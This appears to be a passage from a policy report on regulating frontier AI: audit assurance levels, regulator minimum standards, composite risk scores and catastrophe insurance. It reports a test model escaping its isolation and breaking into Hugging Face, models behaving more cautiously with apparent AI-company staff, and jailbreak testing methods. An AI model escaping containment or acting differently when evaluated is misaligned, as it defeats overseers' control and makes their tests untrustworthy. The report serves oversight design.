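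Critics object that complying with process rules shows that a developer was diligent, not that its model is safe. A recent case at OpenAI partly supports this objection. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) notes that leading laboratories already had many of the controls in the Joint Commitment, but that they don't always work. OpenAI had an internal mechanism to keep a model off the internet during testing, but the model bypassed it and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An inspector who checked only that the mechanism existed would have approved it.

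The same case also shows how a stricter process might have helped. According to Duball, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the break-in. A rule requiring managers to answer such warnings in writing and send unresolved ones to the board might have led someone to act. Even if it hadn't, investigators would have known who had seen the warnings and what they decided.

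Ziosi and colleagues also want to go beyond SB 53, with stronger evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents. Their main disagreement with the critics is over whether regulators know enough to set minimum standards now. The answer can vary by standard. Regulators know enough to require isolated test environments, but not to choose a tolerable chance of catastrophe.

### A minimum that the regulator writes

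In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal minimum standards. The plan would require every large developer's framework to cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For each danger, the developer would have to explain how it tests for it and why the tests are sufficient, state which results would make it act, and say when it would notify the government.

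Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework, which ARI calls compliance, and whether the framework meets the federal minimum, which ARI calls adequacy. Private firms might eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would have to stop further development or release until they settled the dispute. This would close the main gap in SB 53, which lets a developer comply by promising little.

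The plan leaves the level of the minimum to the regulator and doesn't specify how many test attempts are enough or how long a safeguard must hold against experts. ARI models its examiners on the Federal Reserve teams that continuously supervise the largest American banks. Those teams also make many judgments that no formula could replace, but they can fall back on a capital ratio. AI examiners would at first have only their judgment. The requirement would then be enforceable but not auditable in the strict sense, because two competent teams might disagree about whether the same framework was adequate.

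ARI would also let the regulator change the technical standards only if the new set kept the public at least as safe as the previous one. That condition is hard to apply without a common unit of safety. If a regulator replaced a rule that experts must need 100 hours to find a jailbreak with a rule that monitoring must catch 95% of disguised attacks, nobody could say for certain whether the new rule was stricter. Regulators would face this problem often because AI tests quickly become too easy.

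If a developer demonstrates a better safeguard, the regulator could require it of everyone. That would benefit the developer if its rivals found the safeguard expensive. But it might also make companies reluctant to show what they can do, since they could be permanently required to keep a precaution they had adopted voluntarily. Bank regulators have less of this problem, because a bank that holds 12% capital for a few years doesn't normally raise its own minimum by doing so.

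The most measurable part of the plan concerns AI that does AI research. Developers would report quarterly figures such as the share of computing power they devote to autonomous research and the share of the AI's output that people review. A regulator could set a minimum for the second figure. If a company's AI agents produced 100,000 pieces of code in a quarter and the law required people to review at least 5% of them, an auditor could check the company's logs to confirm that staff had reviewed at least 5,000.

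But a reviewer who gets through 400 pieces in an eight-hour day has only 72 seconds for each. ARI anticipates this and would also ask whether the volume and speed of the work still allow people to assess it properly. A minimum review time would help a little, although staff can leave a file open without reading it. A regulator could instead plant known faults in the AI's output and count how many the reviewers catch, much as airports test screeners by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans. Requiring reviewers to catch at least, say, 90% of the faults would set a minimum for how well the review works and let the company decide how to organize it.

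## What an outside auditor can verify

A rule that human reviewers must catch 90% of planted faults helps only if someone outside the company can confirm the catch rate. That auditor needs a criterion, evidence, access to the evidence, the competence to understand it, and enough independence to report bad news. Auditors of frontier AI developers have much less of each than bank auditors, who have all five to a reasonable degree.

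### A bank's accounts and a developer's safety

Auditors check a bank against a published accounting standard, so two auditors who disagree about how to value a loan can at least consult the same rules. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were detailed enough to audit against. Existing laws mostly don't supply such criteria, so an auditor often has to check a company against its own policy.

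A bank's auditor can compare a loan with the signed contract and ask the borrower to confirm the balance. Double-entry bookkeeping also helps reveal omissions, because money that leaves one account has to appear in another. The closest AI counterpart is compute accounting, which tracks what a company does with its chips. If the chips can do 100 units of work a month and the company's records account for only 80, the auditor can ask about the other 20, which may be idle time or an undisclosed training run. But an employee can switch off a safety filter, or carry model weights out on a USB stick, without leaving a gap in the compute records.

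AI developers decide what outside evaluators may see, whereas a bank that withholds records from its auditor risks an unfavorable report. Most evaluators can only send a model inputs and read its outputs, which Brundage and colleagues call black-box access. They usually have a few weeks at most, and sometimes only days.

Accountants have professional exams and licenses, while AI evaluators have no common qualification. Financial auditors also have legal reasons to be careful, since investors can sue them and a US oversight board, the PCAOB, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. AI evaluators have no such board, and an evaluator that publishes an embarrassing finding about a developer's model may not get to test the next one.

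Even with these advantages, financial auditors have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. They promise only "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are right, though much of the public believes they promise more.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how far readers can rely on an audit. The levels range from one where the auditor mostly takes the company's word to one where the auditor assumes that the company may be trying to cheat. The costs in the table are rough guesses.

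| Level | Time and cost | Access | A conclusion it could support | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, and the company's written statements | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed models |
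| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Part of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, staff interviews | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Years, several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, continuous monitoring, any decision or employee | The company has made no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that also defeats the monitoring |
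| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Inspections at short notice and tamper-evident records from the hardware, with several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed limits even if it tried to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

Only AAL-1 was in use when the paper came out. In an early example, the testing group METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. The paper recommended AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading developers. It estimated that AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon. The top level would suit an agreement between the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's companies.

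Many of the paper's 48 writers work for organizations that assess AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits, which could bias the paper. Its price estimates, however, suggest that money isn't the main obstacle. An audit costing $5 million a year would take 1% of the revenue of a company with $500 million in annual revenue.

Brundage and colleagues separate the level of assurance from the standard that the auditor applies. Suppose a developer's framework promises only to "test for dangerous skills where appropriate". An AAL-4 audit could show with near certainty that the company kept this promise, but the public would still not know whether the tests were any good. It would be like proving beyond doubt that a bank met a minimum capital ratio of 1%. If the standard is strict but the audit is shallow, the public can't be sure that the company meets the standard.

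### One claim at two levels

An auditor can't verify the claim "our misuse safeguards are effective" because "effective" is undefined. The company could restate it as a claim that experts need at least 100 hours on average to find a jailbreak.

In an AAL-1 audit, the lowest level of assurance, three testers might spend three weeks attacking the model through its ordinary interface. That gives 360 hours of work, and 300 hours without a successful attack would be enough to support the claim with 95% confidence. An AAL-1 audit can therefore support a precise figure, but only for the version and settings tested. The auditors would have to take the company's word that customers use the same version with the same filters.

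Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an audit is right about one part of a company but misleading about the whole. A developer may protect its public model well but give a large customer a version with fewer safeguards. It may also relax a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still answer it if a user splits it into harmless-looking pieces and sends each from a different account.

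An AAL-3 audit could cover all of this. The auditors would list every version that anyone outside the company can use, and check the logs to see whether the filters stayed on. They would read the internal incident reports and measure how long the company took to block each jailbreak. They would also open accounts under ordinary names and spread an attack over several of them, since a developer that knows which accounts belong to testers can watch those accounts more closely. The report might conclude that the tested safeguards protected every version all year, and that staff blocked nine out of ten known jailbreaks within two days. That is a much stronger finding, although it depends on the company not having tampered with the logs.

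### What the law provides so far

Among California, New York and Illinois, only Illinois will make developers hire an auditor.

| State | Provision | Date | Must developers hire an auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Yearly independent audit of large frontier developers | From January 1, 2028 | Yes |
| California (SB 813) | Criteria for verification organizations that the state designates | By January 1, 2028 | No |
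| California (AB 1405) | State registry, with unregistered auditors barred from audits that state law requires | By January 1, 2029 | No |
| New York | No audit duty in the final RAISE Act, which otherwise applies from January 1, 2027 | None | No |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers all five conditions of an audit. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company may pay the auditor but may not pay more for a favorable result. It must provide all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The lead auditor signs a report on whether the company has "substantially complied", and the company publishes a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it.

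Illinois's audit requirement has a weak criterion. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has a safety framework and follows it, which favors vague frameworks, as California's law does. The auditor also has to assess the company's internal controls in detail, which may reveal more. The law also calls for "generally accepted auditing standards", which exist for accounting but not for AI. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

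California is starting to regulate AI auditors, though it does not yet require audits. The law reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) tells a state agency to decide which organizations are competent to assess AI risks. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the system voluntary. A developer may still have a reason to pay for an audit, because if someone sues over harm from the model, courts can consider the audit as evidence, though not as conclusive evidence. Under the companion law, summarized in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state can remove an auditor from the registry for misconduct.

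New York, by contrast, dropped the yearly compliance audit from its original act when it amended the law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The state may partly make up for this with its own checks. Shanklin's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) reports that the state's research center will check AI companies' work instead of relying on their claims.

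Since August 2, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations of their models and request corrective measures, without waiting for a company to hire an auditor (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). These powers solve much of the problem of access, but they don't settle what standard to audit against, because the EU's code lets companies set many of the definitions that the Commission then enforces. Martino Lena proposes a public list of the points at which developers make judgments that science can't settle, so that developers have to explain each choice and outsiders can compare them. He doesn't want regulators to set fixed safety standards yet.

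### Who the auditors are and who pays them

Most outside safety assessment of frontier AI so far has come from a few nonprofits and companies, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and from government bodies such as AISI. Charities and the developers themselves fund the private evaluators. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide did this work full-time.

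Payment by the client has caused trouble in other industries. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen risked losing both fees if it angered Enron. Credit rating agencies were paid by the issuers of the securities they rated, and this arrangement damaged public trust during the 2008 crisis. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes it as the closest parallel to AI companies funding their own evaluators. Both cases show a motive for leniency and a bad outcome, but not how much the payment contributed to that outcome.

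An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues found that these auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, when 59% actually did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in this group were about 80% less likely to pass a plant falsely, and the plants then cut their pollution. Because the experiment made these changes together, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone. Smoke is also easier to remeasure than the quality of an AI developer's safeguards.

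Illinois's ban on paying for results would not have prevented this problem, because an auditor who gives an unfavorable report can still lose next year's contract. Other professions reduce this fear by limiting the share of a firm's income that can come from one client, often to 10% or 15%. That would be difficult with so few frontier developers. A firm that audited only frontier developers would need at least seven equal clients to keep each below 15% of its fees, and only six companies signed the Joint Commitment in September. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to be higher for AI, or that audit firms might take on other kinds of clients.

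They also recommend a waiting period before an auditor can take a job with a company it has audited. A draft of California's AB 1405 included a 12-month waiting period, but according to CalMatters' summary, the final version only bars auditors from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

Amodei has proposed putting outside evaluators inside frontier companies, with access similar to that of the companies' own risk teams and a right to publish. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports strong criticism of the idea from two specialists. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, expects auditors who are given a desk and invited to Friday drinks to become friends with the staff. The law professor Lilian Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both also distrust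 Anthropic's plan to keep a right to redact findings, even though Amodei rules out redacting findings just because they are unfavorable.

Yet Chiodo also insists that auditors "need access to people, primarily", because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Illinois guarantees access to materials but doesn't mention interviews. Auditors who talk to staff every day will learn more and probably become less detached, so rotating them regularly seems better than keeping them off-site.

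### An evaluator that the whole industry funds

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body modeled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. Developers would submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the body would test it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind.

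Such a body would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, much as the central fund did in Gujarat, but it would still depend on the industry. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore let companies pay for shared testing tools but not fund whoever decides what "safe" means. They also want each company to commit its funding and model access together for several years, so that it can't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Because nobody has yet evaluated frontier models on this scale, they recommend stating openly that the early results are provisional.

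### Secrets, updates and scarce experts

Developers reasonably worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an evaluator with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. Other industries manage similar risks. Before a merger, for example, a separate team can study a company's confidential data in a closed room. Illinois lets developers restrict auditors' note-taking and require them to work on site. Brundage and colleagues describe trials with Anthropic and AISI of special hardware that keeps both the model and the test questions secret during an evaluation, though only on small systems. Such precautions can make an audit harder to review, since an auditor who can't keep notes leaves little for a second auditor to check.

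Another objection is that a developer can change its model the day after the audit. A bank's balance sheet also changes daily, so accountants give an opinion about a particular date. Brundage and colleagues would also have a certificate lapse automatically after any important change. They would have auditors review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, examine each major release or incident when it happens, and use software to monitor the model's everyday behavior. That would work for obvious changes, but there is no agreement on how big a change must be to cancel a certificate.

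A model can also behave differently during an audit. Krywko describes research in which the nonprofit Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but models were more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they recognized the person, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. Auditors can use accounts that look like those of ordinary customers, as in the AAL-3 example, but Transluce's leader, Jacob Steinhardt, says the field doesn't really know how to solve the problem.

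The shortage of qualified people is the hardest objection to answer. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team. If each of the six companies in the Joint Commitment needed 40 auditors, that would take 240 people, a large share of those now doing this work. Brundage and colleagues propose training academic researchers, accrediting auditors and letting one lead firm hire specialists from other firms. The history of product testing suggests that demand can create a profession, but that took many decades. Strict independence rules make the shortage worse, because many of the people who know most about frontier models have worked at the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let these people join an audit as specialists but not lead it.

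### Checking a number and judging a company

An auditor checks a capital ratio by repeating a calculation. Several of the AI measures discussed so far can be checked in a similar way, such as a model's training compute, the number of test attempts or the fastest rate at which data can leave a server. Two competent auditors with the same records should get the same figure, or be able to find out why they didn't.

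Even a simple count can depend on a judgment. When OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, the model sometimes refused a dangerous task, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, according to Martino Lena. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20. Its score is 60% if refusals count as successes and 40% if they count as failures. An auditor can confirm either figure but can't tell from the records which is right. OpenAI's choice is the more cautious one. A law could require every developer to count refusals this way, and auditors could then check the score by counting.

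A counting rule can't settle much of what an AI auditor has to decide, such as whether the company's tests cover the right dangers or whether an engineer who found a serious problem would dare to report it. The Illinois auditor has to say whether a company "substantially" complied, and someone has to judge how much noncompliance that allows. An AI auditor would therefore often do the work of a bank supervisor, who decides whether a bank is well run.

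Bank auditors also use judgment, for instance when they estimate how many loans will go unpaid. But they can state their disagreements in dollars, and a supervisor who distrusts a bank's management can raise the bank's required capital by a specific amount. An AI examiner who finds a weak safety culture has no comparable way to turn that finding into a number, and can only describe the problem and ask for improvements.

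Regulators could at least track whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, as Brundage and colleagues suggest. A regulator could give two teams the same files and ask them to decide separately whether a company meets each of 50 requirements. If they agree on 45, the regulator could rewrite the other five until different teams give the same answers. Two lenient teams would agree perfectly by approving everything, so the regulator should also add some violations to the files and see whether either team finds them.

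## AI versions of the capital ratio: composite scores and financial reserves

Auditors would have less to argue about if regulators condensed the evidence about a model into a few standard scores, as banking rules condense thousands of loans into one ratio. In July 2026, Mehta drafted such scores for models that developers use internally, which are often the most capable and the least covered by law. Other proposals follow bank capital rules more closely by making developers hold money or buy insurance against the harm they might cause.

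### Three scores modeled on Basel

Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR) is Mehta's counterpart to risk-weighted assets. It estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is the model's training compute, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed model in the industry.

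Cumulative Red-Team Hours (CRTH) adds up the hours that experts have spent attacking the model, after multiplying each tester's hours by two weights:

CRTH = sum of (hours × independence × access)

The access weight is 1.0 for testers who can examine the model's internals, but only 0.2 for testers limited to the ordinary customer interface.

The Alignment Robustness Score (ARS) also runs from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently a model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

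Mehta wants requirements to grow in proportion to a model's ECAR but gives no formula, only one illustrative tier. In that tier, a model with an ECAR of at least 5 × 10^25 would need 1,000 weighted hours and an ARS of 0.75. If it fell short, the developer would have to isolate it from networks, stop giving it new users or tools, and have outsiders test it. Mehta would also tighten the requirements for all leading developers when capabilities rise unusually fast, and relax them when progress slows.

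Mehta's example is a research agent with 3 × 10^26 operations of training compute, an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15. Its ECAR is 3.15 × 10^25, below the top tier. But its developer has disclosed only some of the tools the agent can use, so the evaluator uses the highest plausible values for autonomy and reach, 0.85 and 0.25. That raises the ECAR to 6.4 × 10^25, which is in the top tier. The developer therefore has a reason to disclose more.

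The agent's testers have worked 1,680 hours, but these count for only 588.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |

The developer could make up the 412-hour shortfall with 412 hours from government testers who have full access, or with about 1,370 more hours from its own staff.

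### A test with invented numbers

Suppose there is also a lower tier, which starts at an ECAR of 10^25 and requires 500 weighted hours and an ARS of 0.65. A developer's model has 10^26 operations of training compute, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.4, so its ECAR is 2 × 10^25. The developer has 600 weighted hours and an ARS of 0.70, so it complies.

The developer then lets the model install its own code and connects it to more systems. Autonomy rises to 0.9, reach to 0.6 and the ECAR to 5.4 × 10^25. The model now needs 400 more weighted hours and a higher ARS, or the developer has to withdraw the new permissions. This improves on a training compute threshold, which would not reflect the change.

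But two competent assessors could easily differ by 0.1 when rating the model's autonomy. A rating of 0.8 instead of 0.9 would give an ECAR of 4.8 × 10^25 and trigger no new requirements.

The score can also fall when nothing about the model has changed. If a rival launches a model with twice the reach of any before it, every other model's R halves. The ECAR in this example would drop to 2.7 × 10^25, which would put the model back in the lower tier. A model doesn't become less dangerous when a competitor's model spreads further, but Mehta regards the moving scale as an advantage because it keeps up with the industry.

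### Whether doubling the hours halves anything

If testers find no successful attacks, doubling their hours halves the upper limit on their estimate of how often attacks succeed, but the model is exactly as easy to attack as before. As in the tests of safeguards, 300 hours without a success suggest at most one successful attack per 100 hours, and 600 hours suggest at most one per 200.

Testing reduces the danger only if the developer fixes the flaws that testers find, and testers find the easy flaws first. Suppose a model has 20 flaws that each take an average of 100 hours to find and another 20 that each take an average of 10,000. If the developer fixes every flaw found, about 19.2 flaws will remain after 500 hours and 18.1 after 1,000, so doubling the hours removes about 6% of the remaining flaws. If the developer fixes nothing, all 40 flaws remain, but the CRTH is the same.

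Mehta accepts that a heavily tested model isn't always safer, and uses testing hours to measure how much remains unknown. He also wants to discount hours that testers spend on attacks others have already tried.

### Who sets the weights, and what can offset what

Mehta describes the access weights as placeholders. If a regulator raised the independence weight for a developer's own staff from 0.3 to 0.65, the research agent would have 1,008 weighted hours and meet the hours requirement without more testing, although its ARS of 0.62 would still be too low. For ECAR, Mehta wants standard tables so that any trained evaluator would rate autonomy and reach in the same way. A regulator could fix the testing weights in a similar table, which would make the weighted hours auditable. But nobody has data on how much harm an hour of each kind of testing prevents, so the regulator would have to choose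 the weights by convention.

A developer can't use a good result on one of the three scores to excuse a bad result on another. Either too few hours or a low ARS alone leads to stricter controls. A single overall grade would remove this protection, because a developer could make up for a model that misbehaves by buying more testing.

Within a single score, good results on one kind of behavior can still offset bad results on another. The ARS combines several kinds of behavior, and Mehta doesn't specify how. If it were a plain average, a model that scored 0.98 for refusing dangerous requests, 0.97 for following policies and 0.33 for restraint in using tools would average 0.76 and pass, even though it often misuses its tools. A separate minimum for each kind of behavior would prevent this, much as Basel sets a minimum for common equity within total capital.

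ECAR has a similar weakness because it multiplies its parts. If reach (R) is close to zero, the score is too, whatever the compute, so a very capable model in a sealed environment would look harmless until it escaped. Mehta proposes a minimum R for highly capable models.

### Mehta's seven failure modes

| What could go wrong | Main remedies |
|---|---|
| The industry captures the regulator | Waiting periods before officials join AI companies, disclosure of private meetings, in-house experts |
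| The state abuses the regulator's powers | Legal limits on the use of data, an oversight board, court review, laws that expire unless renewed |
| Only large companies can afford to comply | Requirements scaled to capability, free compliance tools, grants |
| Some countries keep weaker rules | International baseline standards, mutual recognition, export controls |
| The rules slow useful research or drive it underground | Cost-benefit reviews, rules only for frontier projects and the main compute suppliers |
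| Companies race to pass a milestone before the rules tighten, or hide their progress | Gradual increases based on past trends, audits, penalties for false reports |
| Companies game the scores | Standard tables, publication of both the company's own ECAR and the standardized one, outside audits |

Mehta considers gaming the most important of these. He compares the standard tables to Basel's output floor but sets no equivalent to its 72.5%. A company would therefore have to publish the gap between its own score and the standardized one, but the gap could be any size.

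He also takes seriously the objection that his scores are "estimates layered on estimates" and could give false assurance. He proposes testing them in a voluntary pilot, with simulated break-ins and other emergencies, before anyone relies on them.

### Making developers hold money

A law could instead require every frontier developer to hold, say, $2 billion to compensate victims. This floor is measured in dollars, and an auditor can check it from bank statements or an insurance policy without knowing anything about AI.

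Most proposals would use insurance rather than cash. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that even when nobody proves they were careless, developers should have to pay for catastrophes up to a cap and carry insurance for that amount. The developers that get ahead may be the ones that most underestimate the risk, and a premium would make them pay now for a remote, uncertain cost. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* adds that insurers, whose own money is at stake, have a reason to check developers accurately.

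*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that when a developer can't pay for all the harm it causes, the other developers pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula might estimate from compute, parameters and AI revenue. Payments would then depend on a composite score, which would raise the same disputes over weights. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance, a shared industry pool and federal reinsurance. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes an insurer that developers jointly own, which would enforce standards and review incidents.

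Investors could also supply the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, and a year's coverage cost 10% to 14% of the sum covered, the bonds would provide about $350 million to $500 million. Each developer's payments would rise or fall with an index of its safety, so the bonds would also need a composite score.

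Any such rule has to specify whose money counts. Many large companies own a subsidiary, known as a captive, that insures only them, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered this. A captive may hold real money, but all of it comes from the company. If the captive lends that money back to its parent, it holds only the parent's promise to repay. Trout therefore argues in a later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, that captives alone should not satisfy an insurance requirement.

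### What insurers offer in 2026

Insurers are mostly trying to avoid AI risk. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) reports that more than 60 US insurers have asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI from their policies, and that regulators have approved more than 80% of the requests. One standard exclusion removes cover for injuries and property damage arising from generative AI (Carrier Management, 2026). A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal (2026) expects insurers to adopt the exclusions rapidly, but says nobody will know how widely they use them until customers renew their policies.

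A few specialist insurers do cover AI, for at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover, while Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Allen also cites two insurance scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who think fears that AI is uninsurable are exaggerated and expect an insurance market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

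Catastrophes are harder to insure than copyright claims. In a later article, Trout finds that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover from commercial insurers. OpenAI's reported cover is 1.5% of that amount.

Insurance against liability also pays only when the developer is legally responsible. The Trump administration favors liability over new safety rules, but Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the law has not settled whether the developer or the user must pay when an AI agent causes harm. If the user were held responsible, a developer's $20 billion of cover could pay victims nothing.

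### Nuclear liability pools

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory AI insurance modeled on nuclear power's. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of each nuclear site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all US reactors owe up to about $166 million per reactor, payable at no more than about $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, these payments could add up to $15.8 billion, bringing total coverage to about $16.3 billion. Congress would have to decide who pays for anything beyond that.

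The system has been sufficient for the one accident it has had to cover, Three Mile Island in 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. But Japan's government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than 20 trillion yen, well over $100 billion, which is several times what the American pools could pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that a cap on liability does not limit the harm itself.

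The pools may also have improved safety through inspections. Nuclear insurers send engineers to inspect plants, and utilities that belong to the industry's own insurer must also join a body called INPO, which inspects its members. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs. Cyber insurers have a worse record. Allen cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that they competed on price and enforced their security requirements inconsistently. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, expects catastrophe insurers to do better because they would have to pool their money and so would have no rivals to undercut them.

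Allen describes an industry report, co-written by people from insurers, Anthropic and OpenAI, that outlines an AI version of the nuclear scheme with $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. If the six companies in the Joint Commitment split a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe about $3.3 billion, 20 times the amount owed per reactor.

The second layer in the nuclear scheme is also a promise to pay after an accident, not money already set aside. That works if the other reactors keep earning money. An AI catastrophe might lead governments to shut down similar models everywhere, or investors to abandon the whole industry, at the same time that the pool needed its members' money. Allen adds that a nuclear accident happens at one known site, while a fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once.

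### How far the money would go

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the owners can lose only their $50 billion, so their expected loss is $500 million a year. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the chance would save the public $2.5 billion a year but the owners only $250 million, so the owners have no financial reason to take it.

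Suppose a law makes the developer buy $20 billion of insurance. A premium that just covered the insurer's expected loss would be $200 million a year. If the insurer can see that the precaution works, it can cut the premium by half, which raises the developer's saving to $350 million, still far less than the precaution costs. Victims of a disaster would also have $70 billion to claim instead of $50 billion. A reserve made up of the developer's own money would not raise the total available to victims, although it would preserve cash that the company might otherwise have spent on chips.

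Insurance adds less for the richest companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each pay $20 billion without it. Friedman's examples of larger disasters are Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion in damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States $16 trillion. Insurance can't undo deaths, and $20 billion of cover would pay for 16% of the hurricane damage and about 0.125% of the pandemic's cost.

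### Evidence about a loss and cover for a loss

A bank's capital and its losses are both sums of money, so a capital ratio shows how large a loss the bank can absorb.

Mehta's research agent has 588 weighted hours and an ECAR of 6.4 × 10^25, or about nine hours per 10^24 weighted operations. This ratio doesn't measure how much harm the company could absorb, because red-team hours and robustness scores are evidence about the chance of a loss. Testing can protect a hospital from a break-in by the agent if testers find the relevant flaw and the developer fixes it. If the agent breaks into the hospital's network anyway, the testing doesn't cover the hospital's losses.

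A financial reserve usually covers a loss only after the victims have suffered it. Bank capital can spare depositors the loss entirely because they would lose only money, but a payment to someone injured by a biological weapon compensates for the injury without preventing it.

The controls that follow from the scores are the part of Mehta's plan that works most like capital. Preventing an agent from sending anything outside its network limits the damage whether it fails because of a hacker, a bad instruction or a goal nobody knew it had.

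### The case for a crude score

Mehta argues that even a rough estimate is useful if companies have to make it, document it, connect it to specific controls and let outsiders review it. AI Frontiers makes a similar case for its safety index, arguing that investors wouldn't buy the bonds unless developers published their risk measures and accepted audits. If the bonds failed to sell at a plausible price, that would suggest the risk was higher than developers had assumed.

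A shared score could also expose the companies that do the least, even if nobody agreed on the weights. Mehta's weights can't exceed 1, so a company whose testers have worked 100 hours can score at most 100, far short of a 1,000-hour minimum.

The research agent's 1,680 hours, by contrast, could pass or fail depending on the weights used in the score. A regulator could therefore hold back the first company's model immediately. It should treat the agent's score only as a reason to examine what the testers tried, what they found and what the developer fixed.
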